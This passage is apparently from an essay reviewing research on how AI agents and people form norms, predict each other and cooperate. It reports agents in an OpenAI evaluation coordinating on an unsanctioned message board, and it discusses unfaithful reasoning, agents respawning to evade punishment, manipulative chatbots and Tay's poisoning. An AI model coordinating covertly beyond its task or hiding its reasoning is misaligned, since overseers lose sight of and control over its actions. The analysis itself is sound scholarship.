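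The pointless rule seems to have helped by giving agents more practice at enforcement. An agent can't tell which rule is useful, and both rules require the same skills of spotting, chasing and hitting a rule-breaker. With two forbidden colours, it has more chances to learn those skills early on.

The extra rule clearly raised the group's total score only in the middle of training. Every correct punishment lowers the total by 20 points and every mistaken one lowers it by 55, so the rule had to prevent a lot of poisoning to make up for those losses. The benefit tended to be greater when the poison took longer to work or there were more kinds of berry, but it didn't increase steadily with either.

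Köster and colleagues supplied the rules and rewarded agents for punishing correctly, so the agents learned to maintain an order they hadn't designed. They did so without understanding the reason for the useful rule, since an agent that avoids a berry to escape punishment doesn't need to know that the berry is poisonous. A newcomer could learn the rule in the same way, if it survived enough punishment to learn it.

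### Agents that found one another

In all these experiments, researchers brought the agents together. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) asked what would make agents seek each other out. Two agents moved around a circular line and could sense only when they crossed something, which might be the other agent, a "shadow" that moved along with the other agent, or a fixed object. They came to prefer each other's company when rewarded for imitating and being imitated, or for influencing and being influenced, but not when rewarded for a kind of curiosity that favoured surprises in places they had expected to predict. So in this experiment, an interest in predicting the world wasn't enough to make agents sociable.

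A much larger group of agents met by accident in July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but many had received impossible tasks by mistake, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a software service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board within a few days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

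The agents soon developed conventions. They gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, and marked messages with the sender's and intended reader's names. They used words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to coordinate their work. METR also found that some agents assigned jobs to others, which often delegated parts of those jobs.

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, interprets the board as a social order whose conventions came to bind the agents that made them. In one case, an agent that had promised to take part in a risky experiment tried to delay. Another agent reminded it of its commitment, and the first agent's written reasoning ended with a decision to keep the promise. Grinbaum warns that such reasoning may not reveal what caused the behaviour. Still, the exchange resembles norm-following as Bicchieri describes it, in which people act partly on what they believe others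 think they ought to do. It goes beyond agreeing on a label, because keeping the promise could have made the agent fail at its own task.

Outsiders could join this order. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board and joined work already under way. They could do this without having practised with its members because the conventions used ordinary words. An agent that had never seen the board could guess what STOP meant. The agents in Hanabi had only colours and numbers, so a newcomer had no way to guess what their private codes meant.

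It is less clear how far this order depended on the agents being alike. The evaluation used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, but OpenAI made them all. Grinbaum points out that the agents had already learned words such as "commitment" and "veto" from human writing. The mixed naming games suggest that agents don't need to share a model, but neither the games nor the board included agents without a common language. Such agents might find it much harder to join.

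People know the same words, so in principle they could have followed the conversation too, but agents can converse too fast for a human reader to keep up. METR's investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

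## How well can people and AI systems predict each other?

METR's investigators were trying to work out what a group of agents had already done, but people who use an AI system have to predict what it will do. They usually judge it by what they have seen it do so far. If a chatbot has summarized a meeting well for Ann, she may let it answer her emails too. She would reason the same way about a new colleague, and would often be right, because she knows roughly which abilities go together in people.

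### From one answer to the next

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to judge how it will do on another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, in subjects ranging from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimate.

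The researchers also give an example of how a more capable model can serve people worse. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and fails at everything else. Another can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the simpler single-variable kind. Suppose Ann has ten questions of each of these three types. She soon sees that the first model can only do arithmetic, so she gives it only those ten questions and gets ten right answers. The second model impresses her, so she gives it all thirty, and a third of the answers she relies on are wrong.

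To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would revise their estimates. They then compared the human expectations BERT predicted with the performance of eight larger models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When mistakes were penalised so heavily that a user should be 99 per cent sure before relying on an answer, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca came first with 0.392. That gap is small, the human expectations were BERT's estimates, and newer models have since replaced all eight. The result is some evidence that a more capable model can be harder to predict, but weaker evidence that more capable models usually are.

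People may misjudge models because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them and people solved 67 per cent, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people found hard, though this difficulty affected their predictions about half as much as when they were predicting another person.

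In a second experiment, participants saw two sets of problems with these success rates:

| | Problems easy for people | Problems hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78% | 23% |
| AI | 66% | 66% |

Participants in one experiment practised by assigning 60 problems to a person or an AI and seeing each result, then decided who should do ten problems of each type. The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. When the AI had a name and a chatty manner, 34 per cent of participants gave it everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 per cent did, and the share who chose the best plan rose from 55 to 73 per cent. These figures are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but they suggest that making an AI seem more like a person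 can make it harder to predict, because people then apply what they know about people.

The same habit can also make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some useless answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. Some of the mistakes were understandable, such as answering a question about which brand of car seat to buy by explaining where to install the seat, while others were strange, such as answering it with advice about baby food. Of the parents who saw strange mistakes, 39 per cent chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw understandable ones. Dreyfuss and Raux treat this difference as an error, since both kinds of answer were equally useless. It may be partly reasonable, though, because users can more easily guard against mistakes they can imagine beforehand.

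### What will it choose?

People need to predict whether an AI will answer correctly, but they may also want to predict what it will choose when the right choice depends on someone's preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) had 300 Americans make choices in nine economic problems and predict what a chatbot, GPT-4o, would choose on behalf of a human user. The experiment took place in January 2025, and participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions.

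| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also expected GPT-4o to be like them personally. Someone who gave away ten tokens more than average expected GPT-4o to give away about three and a half more.

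When He and colleagues asked another 300 people to predict human choices, these participants projected their own preferences about as strongly as those predicting the AI had. But their average predictions were much more accurate. They expected 56 per cent of people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55 per cent did. Projection failed with GPT-4o because its choices were too unlike the participants' own. Participants who had used AI more were no better at predicting it.

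He and colleagues had GPT-4o answer without reasoning first, and they expect that newer models may come closer to what people imagine. They also show how a more suitable AI could leave its user worse off. Suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the choice made for her and the one she would have wanted. She has no time to study the problem, and if she follows a rule of thumb, she loses 1 on average. The AI misses by 2.1, but she thinks it misses by half as much. She expects to lose about 1.1 (1.05²) by using it, so she keeps to her rule of thumb. A new version misses by 1.9. She now expects to lose about 0.9, lets the AI decide, and actually loses 3.6.

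### Playing against a model

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a game in which players have to predict their opponents' choices before making their own. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3, and players who tie share the prize. If everyone picked at random, the average would be about 50, so a player should pick about 33 or lower. If the others work this out too, the player should pick an even lower number, and players who follow the reasoning to its end all pick 0.

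The students picked 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who picked 0 rose from 4 to 15 per cent. Of the 11 students who picked 0 against the models, six said they expected the models to reason their way to 0, and four said they expected the models to cooperate by sharing the prize. Every student played against other students first, so practice may explain some of the difference. In the three sessions where students had already played several similar games, the gap between the averages was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

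Both models picked 50. The students who picked 0 had therefore made a very bad forecast, but they would still have won. The average of 0, 50 and 50 is 33.3, two-thirds of that is 22.2, and 0 is closer to 22.2 than 50 is. Because any number below 50 would have won, their mistake did not hurt their result, and they could have kept making it for a long time if nobody had told them what the models picked.

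He and colleagues included a version of the same game, and their participants made the opposite mistake, expecting the AI to pick 49 on average when GPT-4o picked 24. Barak and Costa-Gomes used older models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. A player who had learned from those two that chatbots pick 50 would have been wrong about GPT-4o. People can also change how they play, but a developer can replace a model overnight without changing the name users see.

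### Do better models become harder to predict?

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) provides evidence against a general trend towards unpredictability. It describes a statistical method for predicting a model's decisions from the probabilities it states. The method worked better for more capable models, even with new kinds of instruction and in unfamiliar subjects. Their decisions were less erratic than those of weaker models and came closer to following a simple threshold, like those of someone who takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 40 per cent.

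More capable models may also make fewer of the mistakes that people would expect. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports on tasks in which models forecast the next number in a series. Suppose each number is a fifth of the one before, plus random noise. If the last number was 50, the best forecast is 10, but people overestimate how much of the past will continue and might say 25. Small models made the same kind of error, while the forecasts of large, advanced models were close to the best possible. A person's own guess is therefore a better guide to a small model's forecast than to a large one's, while calculating the right answer works better for predicting a large model.

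So a model can become easier for a researcher to predict and harder for an ordinary user. The researcher can fit a formula to a record of many answers, while Ann has only the few answers she remembers and her experience of people. Reading a model's reasoning could help her, but developers, including OpenAI in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), report that the written reasoning of some 2026 models has become a less reliable guide to their behaviour.

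### What models can predict about people

Vafa and colleagues' use of BERT also tested whether a machine can predict people. Given one case in which people had revised their estimate of a model and one in which they hadn't, BERT correctly identified the revision about 81 per cent of the time. GPT-4, a far more capable model, did so 64 per cent of the time. The comparison was unequal, since BERT had been trained on more than 18,000 human responses and GPT-4 was given ten examples. Still, it suggests that a model's general ability may matter less for this task than data on the behaviour being predicted.

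Predicting what people will do is harder than predicting what they say. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared language models with human raters at predicting the health behaviour of people described in short scenarios. The models did about as well as the raters, but both sets of predictions differed from how people really behaved. For example, someone might predict that a man who wants to get fit will go for a run this evening, when he will in fact stay on the sofa. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people. An AI system with access to years of someone's messages would know more, though this study doesn't show how much that would help.

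Models can also be too good at a task to predict how people will do it. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) report that models that predict the next word have become better at that task in the last few years but worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' huge amount of training text and superior memory. For example, a reader may slow down at a word because she has forgotten something from the previous page. A model that remembers the page can easily predict the word, so it would have to predict what she forgets in order to predict that she slows down.

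To coordinate with a person, an AI system has to predict how that person will respond to its actions. If it offers Rose a discount, it has to predict whether she will accept, haggle or become suspicious, and her past purchases may not be enough to predict this. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (2026) checked the experiments in 25 papers on language models and found none that met its three conditions for testing this kind of prediction. In one of the papers, for example, people played a game with a model, but the researchers scored only how the game went. A system could do well in such a game without predicting anything, as the random traders did in their auction.

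### The box an AI had already filled

An AI that can't predict people may still affect them if they believe it can. Naito and Shirado tested this on 1,305 people in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), using a version of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about prediction.

In the main version, a participant sees two boxes and can take both or only Box B. Box A holds $1. The researchers tell her that an AI has already predicted her choice. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. Her choice cannot change what is inside.

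| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes earns $1 more in either column. In the second study, 15 per cent of participants took only Box B when a random generator had filled it, compared with 42 to 45 per cent when they believed that an AI had filled it by predicting their choice. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference. The researchers had actually fixed the AI's "prediction" in advance.

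Each person who takes only Box B gives up $1. About 43 per cent of people did so across the AI conditions of the first two studies, so the average loss per person was about 43 cents. That is about 11 per cent of the $4 they could have had if Box B was full, or 43 per cent of the $1 they could have had if it was empty.

Someone might take only Box B because she treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. Suppose she thinks the AI is right with probability q. She then expects 3q dollars from taking only Box B, and q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4, or 4 − 3q, dollars from taking both. On this reasoning, she should take only Box B if q is above two-thirds. But participants who faced the AI thought it would be right only about 62 or 63 per cent of the time on average, and those who took one box gave much the same estimates as those who took both.

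Belief in the AI's accuracy therefore can't be the whole explanation. Naito and Shirado suggest that people also differ in how far they feel they should act as they had expected to. Some may have been confused, although all had passed a comprehension check and people who knew more about AI were more likely to give up the dollar. Human experts' predictions also had this effect. In a third study with imaginary situations, such as whether to accept a job interview with a rival company, people gave up the guaranteed benefit in 27 per cent of cases after an AI's prediction, 37 per cent after a human expert's and 11 per cent with no prediction.

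In the last study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the result after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted "only B", and for the other half it always predicted "both". Over the five rounds, the share who took only Box B stayed about the same in the first group but fell to 31 per cent in the second, so the prediction of "both" was right more and more often. Across the two groups, the AI's accuracy rose from 51 to 59 per cent, even though its predictions stayed the same.

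Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Ordinary learning could also explain it, because people who kept finding Box B empty had good reason to start taking Box A as well. Either way, anyone who looked only at the AI's record would think it was getting better at predicting people, but the participants' own estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58 per cent. Even so, in the final round they were twice as likely to leave the dollar behind as people facing the random generator in the earlier study.

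### Giving way

AI can also affect how well people predict one another. In 2023, Hirokazu Shirado and colleagues published an experiment on this, *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*. As Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) describe it in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles in a coordination task repeated over many rounds. Shirado's team varied whether the vehicles helped with braking or steering and whether the drivers could communicate. The team tracked who gave way, including after switching the assistance off.

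Shirado and colleagues found that automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way. With automatic steering, drivers did not learn to return each other's concessions, even after the assistance ended. This difference makes sense if people use concessions to predict one another. When Rose pulls over for Bill on Monday, he learns that she is willing to give way and may feel that he should do the same for her on Tuesday. If her car would have steered aside anyway, he learns little about her and has less reason to return the favor. The cars may avoid a collision just as well, but the drivers don't build the shared history that would let them manage without the assistance.

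Yasseri and colleagues conclude that having an AI partner neither consistently strengthens nor consistently weakens cooperation. People often cooperate less with a partner they believe is artificial, and some studies find that they exploit such partners more readily and feel less guilty doing so. In a 2019 experiment, people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes misled them about which it was. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but this advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing a bot.

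Better prediction alone wouldn't have solved this problem. A person who sees that a bot keeps cooperating can predict its next move well and still feel no obligation to return the favour. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish between responding to a partner's actions and feeling that one owes the partner something. Incentives can partly make up for the missing obligation. Yasseri and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed were machines.

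Their review compares studies without calculating an average effect, so some of the variation may come from differences in method. There are also good reasons to expect real variation. A bot that punishes defection gives people a different reason to cooperate from one that merely seems friendly, and neither reason applies when two people each send an agent to bargain for them.

### Does better prediction bring power?

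The evidence so far suggests that people and AI systems may predict each other unequally well. Loewith (2025), in *Mutual Prediction in Human-AI Coevolution*, proposes that how well each party predicts the other helps determine what kind of relationship they have, how stable it is and which of them holds power. People have generally predicted the animals they domesticated, the plants they ate and the tools they made better than any of these could predict them. Loewith argues that AI is the first thing people have encountered that may be able to predict them better than they can predict it. She classifies prediction by degree, from following fixed rules up to a speculative ability to read minds, and uses this scale to plot how well people predict an AI against how well the AI predicts them.

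The map is useful for comparing cases, but a relationship's position on it doesn't show that prediction gave either party its power. A farmer can predict his sheep, but he also has a fence and a dog to control them. The Hadza hunters who burned honeycomb correctly predicted what honeyguides would do, but they needed fire to act on that prediction. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to change how well one party predicts the other and keep everything else the same.

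Game theory suggests that an imbalance in prediction is most dangerous where interests conflict. Suppose Bill plays matching pennies for a dollar a round against an AI that correctly foresees his move 60 per cent of the time. The AI wins an average of 20 cents a round from him. If the two are instead drivers approaching each other on a narrow road, an AI that can foresee whether Bill will keep to his left or his right does the same, and both get past. Bill doesn't need to predict the AI, as long as he chooses first and keeps to his choice.

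Naito and Shirado's experiment raises a different problem for Loewith's hypothesis. Their AI could not predict anyone, so it would rank at the bottom of her scale, but it still led many people to give up a dollar. Part of the power that Loewith attributes to prediction may come from a reputation for predicting well, which a system can gain long before it has the ability.

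## Would a wider spread of minds undermine cooperation?

People and AI systems already misjudge each other, and the minds people deal with may soon vary much more. Developers keep building new kinds of AI system, and people may one day alter their own brains. R. Scott Bakker, a Canadian novelist and philosopher, thinks such changes would destroy the everyday understanding that lets people work together. Others think social pressure, readable code, law or competition could keep very different minds cooperating.

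In Bakker's short story "Crash Space", people can adjust their emotions at will. In the exchange of caps, Bill was willing to give Rose his cap if he expected hers in return, because guilt would have spoiled the gain from cheating her. If he can switch off his guilt, he again does better by cheating, and Rose, knowing this, keeps her cap. Bill can promise to leave the guilt on, but he could also switch off whatever would make him feel bound by the promise. Bakker uses the term "crash space" for situations like this, where our usual ways of solving a problem still seem to apply but no longer work.

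### Bakker's argument

*Welcome to the Crash Space we call Eaarth* reproduces a 2015 comment in which Bakker set out his argument in numbered steps. The comment concerned people who alter themselves, but he has since made similar claims about artificial minds. Extended to both, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People understand one another by shortcuts. They respond to a few cues, such as a smile or a pause, and know almost nothing about what is happening in the other person's brain. This is an empirical claim.
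2. Shortcuts work only while their background stays stable, so that a cue remains a reliable sign of the same thing. This is close to true by definition, but how much change a particular shortcut can survive is an empirical question.
3. People's understanding of one another therefore depends on a stable background, which includes their having similar brains.
4. Altering human minds, or adding large numbers of artificial ones, changes that background. This is an empirical forecast.
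5. People will therefore stop being able to understand one another.

Bakker told Krašovec and Bauer, in *Scarlett Johansson leaps to your lips*, that he considers his theory empirical and expects neuroscience to settle it. There is already good evidence that people rely on shortcuts. In an essay he wrote around 2017, Bakker (2026) describes experiments with a game called Cyberball. A volunteer in a brain scanner plays catch on a screen with two players she believes are people. A program controls both players, and they soon stop throwing her the ball. She feels hurt, and some of the brain regions involved in physical pain become active. A few moving shapes and a false belief are enough to produce this response. But the experiments don't show that shortcuts are all people have. The volunteer would presumably reason differently about the game once she learned that the other players weren't people,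 even if she still felt hurt.

The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that the background will change faster than people can learn new cues. Bakker's comment partly supplies it. He expects that once people can alter themselves freely, the links between cues and minds will vary endlessly, leaving nothing stable to learn. That would be enough if it were true, but most people who altered themselves would still want their friends to understand them, and most companies want customers to know roughly what a product will do. Both would therefore have reason to keep some cues reliable.

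Losing a shortcut can even improve prediction. Bakker gives an example, which he admits is simplistic, of teachers who used to call some struggling students lazy. As science explains more of what goes on in students' brains, such judgements come to seem improper, and he expects moral judgement in general to become harder. However, a teacher who knows that a student is dyslexic can predict the student's work better than one who thinks he is lazy.

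### Cracking the code

Bakker's posts from April 2026 are about AI systems that understand people's cues too well. He starts from the linguist Edward Sapir's description of nonverbal communication as a code "written nowhere, known by none, and understood by all". Bakker thinks people can rely on one another's smiles and tones of voice only because nobody knows the code well enough to exploit it. An AI system with enough data on human behaviour could learn the code, and a company could use it to sell subscriptions. Its customers would feel no coercion, but people would slowly lose their ability to trust one another and act together.

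Bakker compares this to computer security. He says Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software within weeks. The software had been safe enough while such flaws were hard to find. He thinks human communication is also full of weaknesses, which did little harm as long as only other slow-thinking humans could exploit them.

Con artists and advertisers have long exploited these weaknesses without destroying society, though they could not hold a separate conversation with every customer at once. Bakker's comparison between software and people is useful because a programmer who learns of a flaw can often fix it, but nobody can issue an update that stops people from warming to a friendly voice. Still, neither post includes any measurement of trust, and his forecast of social collapse goes well beyond his evidence.

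These posts also describe a different danger from the one in his original argument. A manipulative chatbot succeeds by seeming human, so an AI that seemed thoroughly alien would probably trigger fewer of people's reflexes. To find out whether differences between minds themselves threaten cooperation, we need to look at how they could cause it to fail.

### What could go wrong

One problem is that different things stand out to different minds. In *How could we make a social robot?*, the psychologist Nick Chater (2023) describes a woman at a crowded conference who sees a colleague arrive. She waves, points to her own name badge and gestures towards the registration desk. The colleague understands that she can collect her badge there. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look like a bossy instruction to go and register. A robot with a camera on a tall pole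 could see the desk over the crowd. If the woman didn't realise this and made the same gesture, the robot would reasonably take her friendly hint as an order.

Focal points can fail in the same way. Suppose Rose and a delivery drone have to settle on a place for a parcel without communicating. Rose looks on the doorstep, but the drone has left the parcel on the roof, the first flat surface it reached. This is a failure of coordination, since they shared the goal of getting the parcel to her. It can turn into a failure of cooperation if Rose concludes that the drone's owner has cheated her and refuses to pay.

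Reputation and punishment also depend on being able to tell who did what. Suppose Bill feels no guilt, and he and Rose expect to exchange caps nine more times on average, without knowing which time will be the last. Cheating today earns him 3 instead of 2. If Rose recognizes him afterwards, she will keep her cap, and each later exchange will be worth 1 to him instead of 2, so he can expect to lose 9. Even if she has only a one in five chance of recognizing him, his expected loss is 1.8, more than the 1 he gains. But if Bill is a program that can delete itself after cheating and come back as a fresh copy under a new name, Rose has nobody to punish. He loses nothing, so he should cheat every time. She could refuse to deal with newcomers, but then honest newcomers would suffer too.

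Copying doesn't always weaken reputation. If one copy of an agent cheats Rose, she learns much more about how the other copies would act than she would learn about a man from his brother. She can then stop dealing with all of them, if she can tell that they are copies. Memory loss is harder to benefit from, because partners who know that an agent forgets every exchange can cheat it repeatedly. Institutions that count individuals would also be in trouble. Philosophers have asked what would become of "one person, one vote" if a mind could split into a million minds the day before an election and merge again the day after.

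Speed matters because misunderstandings are common and people need time to clear them up. Suppose two agents exchange caps repeatedly using tit-for-tat, and one wrongly records that the other kept its cap. It retaliates, the other retaliates in the next exchange, and they continue to alternate. In each exchange one agent gets 3 and the other gets 0, so they average 1.5 each instead of 2. Two neighbours who made this mistake in a weekly exchange would probably talk it over within a fortnight and lose very little. Two programs that make a hundred exchanges a second would each lose about 500 in the ten seconds it might take their owners to notice. More forgiving programs could avoid this cycle, but their designers would have to foresee it. When only one side is fast, the slower one may not get to correct anything. If Rose takes ten seconds to query an offer that a program revises a hundred times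 a second, her query will be a thousand versions out of date.

Finally, finding out what an unfamiliar mind wants takes effort. Suppose Rose still believes in fair exchange, but only 40 per cent of the agents she meets are honest. She keeps her cap, which is worth 1 to her, as she did when she doubted Bill. If she could tell which agents were honest, she would exchange caps only with them and end up with 1.4 on average, so finding out is worth up to 0.4 to her. With a neighbour she has known for years, it takes almost no effort. But if examining a strange new mind takes effort equivalent to 0.5, she won't exchange caps with anyone, and even the honest agents will lose their chance.

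### Order without agreement

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue that societies last because they have ways of preventing and settling conflicts, including a shared sense of how to behave. They deny that societies work because their members share the same goals. They think people disagree deeply and that no amount of argument will change this.

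Leibo and colleagues start from Millikan's account of conventions as patterns that people copy because of precedent. To tell whether someone is following a convention when she says "hello", we can imagine rewriting her memories so that she remembers people saying "duck duck duck" wherever they had said "hello". If she would then greet people with "duck duck duck", she is following precedent. A convention alone can't stop people from doing something they would otherwise prefer, but in this theory a norm can, because people also have conventions about what to approve and disapprove of. Leibo and colleagues call signs of approval or disapproval sanctions.

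A population can therefore develop norms if its members respond to precedent and sanctions. They don't need to share values or know what a norm is for, just as the agents in the berry experiment learned to avoid a poison without knowing it was poisonous. Sanctions can also work without causing shame. Leibo and colleagues suggest that machines might sanction one another by restricting access to data, computing power or networks. If agents that cheat lose their place in the market, Rose can deal with an agent whose motives she doesn't understand.

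This is a strong reply to the worry about opaque motives, but it relies on some similarity between minds. Leibo and colleagues treat each agent as something like a language model, which acts by continuing patterns from its memory. To simplify the mathematics, they give all agents the same network and let only their memories differ. They interpret the shared network as a common culture and say the theory should still work if the networks are close enough, but the dispute is about how close they need to be.

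Under their definition, two expressions mean nearly the same thing to an agent if swapping one for the other barely changes what it expects to come next. Agents with different networks could therefore disagree about which actions are alike. Suppose Ann tells off an office assistant for opening her letters. A human assistant would realize that he shouldn't read her emails either. An artificial one that groups envelopes with parcels and emails with databases might learn a different rule from the same reprimand, and stop opening her letters but keep reading her emails.

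When everyone has to play their part, slight unreliability in each person can also make the group much more likely to fail. In the model, the probability that a group completes a pattern is the product of its members' probabilities. If each member does the right thing 99 per cent of the time, a group of ten will succeed about 90 per cent of the time, and a group of a hundred only about 37 per cent. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't know how to behave on the London Underground and disrupts everybody's journey by stepping onto the tracks. Many customs are less fragile. For example, a queue still works if one person pushes in.

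Sanctions don't solve the problem of identity either, because the agent that receives them must still exist to change its behavior. They also give power to anyone who can produce them with little effort. In 2016, a group of users deliberately taught Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, to make offensive remarks. Tay responded to feedback, as the theory requires, but couldn't distinguish whose feedback deserved attention. An agent that learns quickly from everyone will be vulnerable to any group with enough copies to outnumber the rest.

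### Reading each other's code

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, without sanctions or future interactions. Suppose Bill and Rose each submit a program to exchange caps for them, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Rose's program gives if the other program's code is identical to its own, and keeps otherwise.

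| Bill's program | What Rose's program does | Bill gets | Rose gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of Rose's | Gives | 2 | 2 |
| Always keeps | Keeps | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives | Keeps | 0 | 3 |

If Bill submits anything other than an exact copy, Rose's program keeps its cap and he gets 1 at most. He should therefore submit the copy, and if he does, Rose has no reason to change hers. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium. Giving is safe because a program written to cheat would have different code, and Rose's program would detect the difference before handing anything over.

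But Rose's program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If Bill's programmer wrote the same rule with one extra space, both programs would keep their caps. This version therefore supports the view that cooperation depends on likeness more than the view that it doesn't.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld described a more tolerant program, which can cooperate with programs written quite differently from it. With a small probability, say 10 per cent, it gives without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. Suppose Rose uses this program. If Bill's program always keeps, he gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. If his program always gives, hers always gives too, and he gets 2. If they both use Oesterheld's program, each simulates the other simulating it until one of the simulations gives without looking,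 which takes ten levels on average. Each level above then copies the choice below, so both programs give.

Opaque motives and lost reputations hardly matter for agents that can read each other's code. Rose's program doesn't need information about the goals of Bill's program or whether the two will ever meet again. There is also less need to correct mistakes afterwards, since the programs check each other first. However, each must be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, or Bill could show Rose one program and use another. Readable code can also be hard to understand. Someone looking at the billions of numbers in a large neural network can't easily tell what it will do, and a full simulation may take a lot of computing power or be forbidden by the network's owner.

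Players who can read each other's programs still need a focal point to help them settle on one of many possible agreements. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support a wide range of outcomes, as long as both players do at least as well as they could guarantee for themselves. Suppose Bill and Rose can share $10 if their programs agree on a division. Rose's program accepts only $6 for her and $4 for him, while Bill's accepts only an even split. They get nothing, even though each can read the other's program perfectly. They would have needed to agree on a division before writing their programs.

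People can't take part directly in this kind of cooperation because they have no code to show. Two AI systems might therefore trust each other on terms that neither could offer a person. That would add to the imbalance that exists when an AI can predict people better than they can predict it.

### Rules written for strangers

People often deal safely with strangers whose motives they can't judge, because they know which rules apply and what happens to anyone who breaks them. Suppose Bill uses an AI agent to exchange caps with Rose under a contract, and a court will make Bill pay 3 if it finds that his agent cheated. Cheating gains him 1, so he should make sure the agent is honest if the chance of being caught is above one third. Rose doesn't have to understand the agent, as long as Bill controls it and dislikes losing money.

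Making Bill liable also deals with much of the problem of copying. He can delete the agent that cheated, but he will still have to pay. The law already treats companies this way, and a company can owe a debt long after everyone who incurred it has left. Liability works only if somebody records who is responsible for each agent, and only up to the amount the owner can pay. If Bill's agent could make $50 by cheating and he has only $20, the threat of a larger fine won't deter him. A deposit would ensure that he paid the $20, but not the other $30.

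A court is too slow to interrupt two software agents that make a hundred exchanges a second, so it can only award compensation afterwards. Rules can prevent some of the damage by limiting how fast agents may act or by requiring them to stop after several failed exchanges in a row, but owners would then lose part of the advantage of using fast agents.

Written rules can replace a missing focal point. If the operator publishes a rule that the drone leaves parcels on the doorstep, Rose no longer has to guess. But nobody can write a rule for everything. Leibo and colleagues think explicit rules work best for broad prohibitions, and less well where the right behaviour depends on details of the context. Suppose the contract says Bill's agent must send Rose "a cap", and it sends her a bottle cap. A human judge would decide in her favour because everyone knows what she meant, but would be relying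 on the same kind of shared understanding that Bakker expects to disappear.

Chater thinks people constantly fill such gaps by imagining what they would have agreed if they had negotiated. He calls this virtual bargaining and compares it to case law, because each unspoken agreement sets a precedent for later ones. Bill and Rose would never have agreed on a bottle cap, so neither needs the contract to exclude it. An artificial agent that could imagine the same bargain would cause far fewer disputes. Chater acknowledges that it is hard to explain how people with conflicting interests imagine the same bargain, and very different minds might find it harder to do so. They could compensate with longer contracts and more frequent arbitration, but both cost money and might not be worth it for an exchange of caps.

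### Would competition favour cooperation?

People have to design and maintain laws, but some values may arise without anyone planning them. In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a world with perhaps trillions of AI systems, none powerful enough to rule the rest. Many people fear that competition in such a world would eliminate every value that doesn't help a system gain resources. Millidge replies that kindness and love evolved among humans under fierce competition. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, and it will last longer if its members have ways to discourage cheating. He thinks competition among AI systems might favour recognizably similar values for similar reasons.

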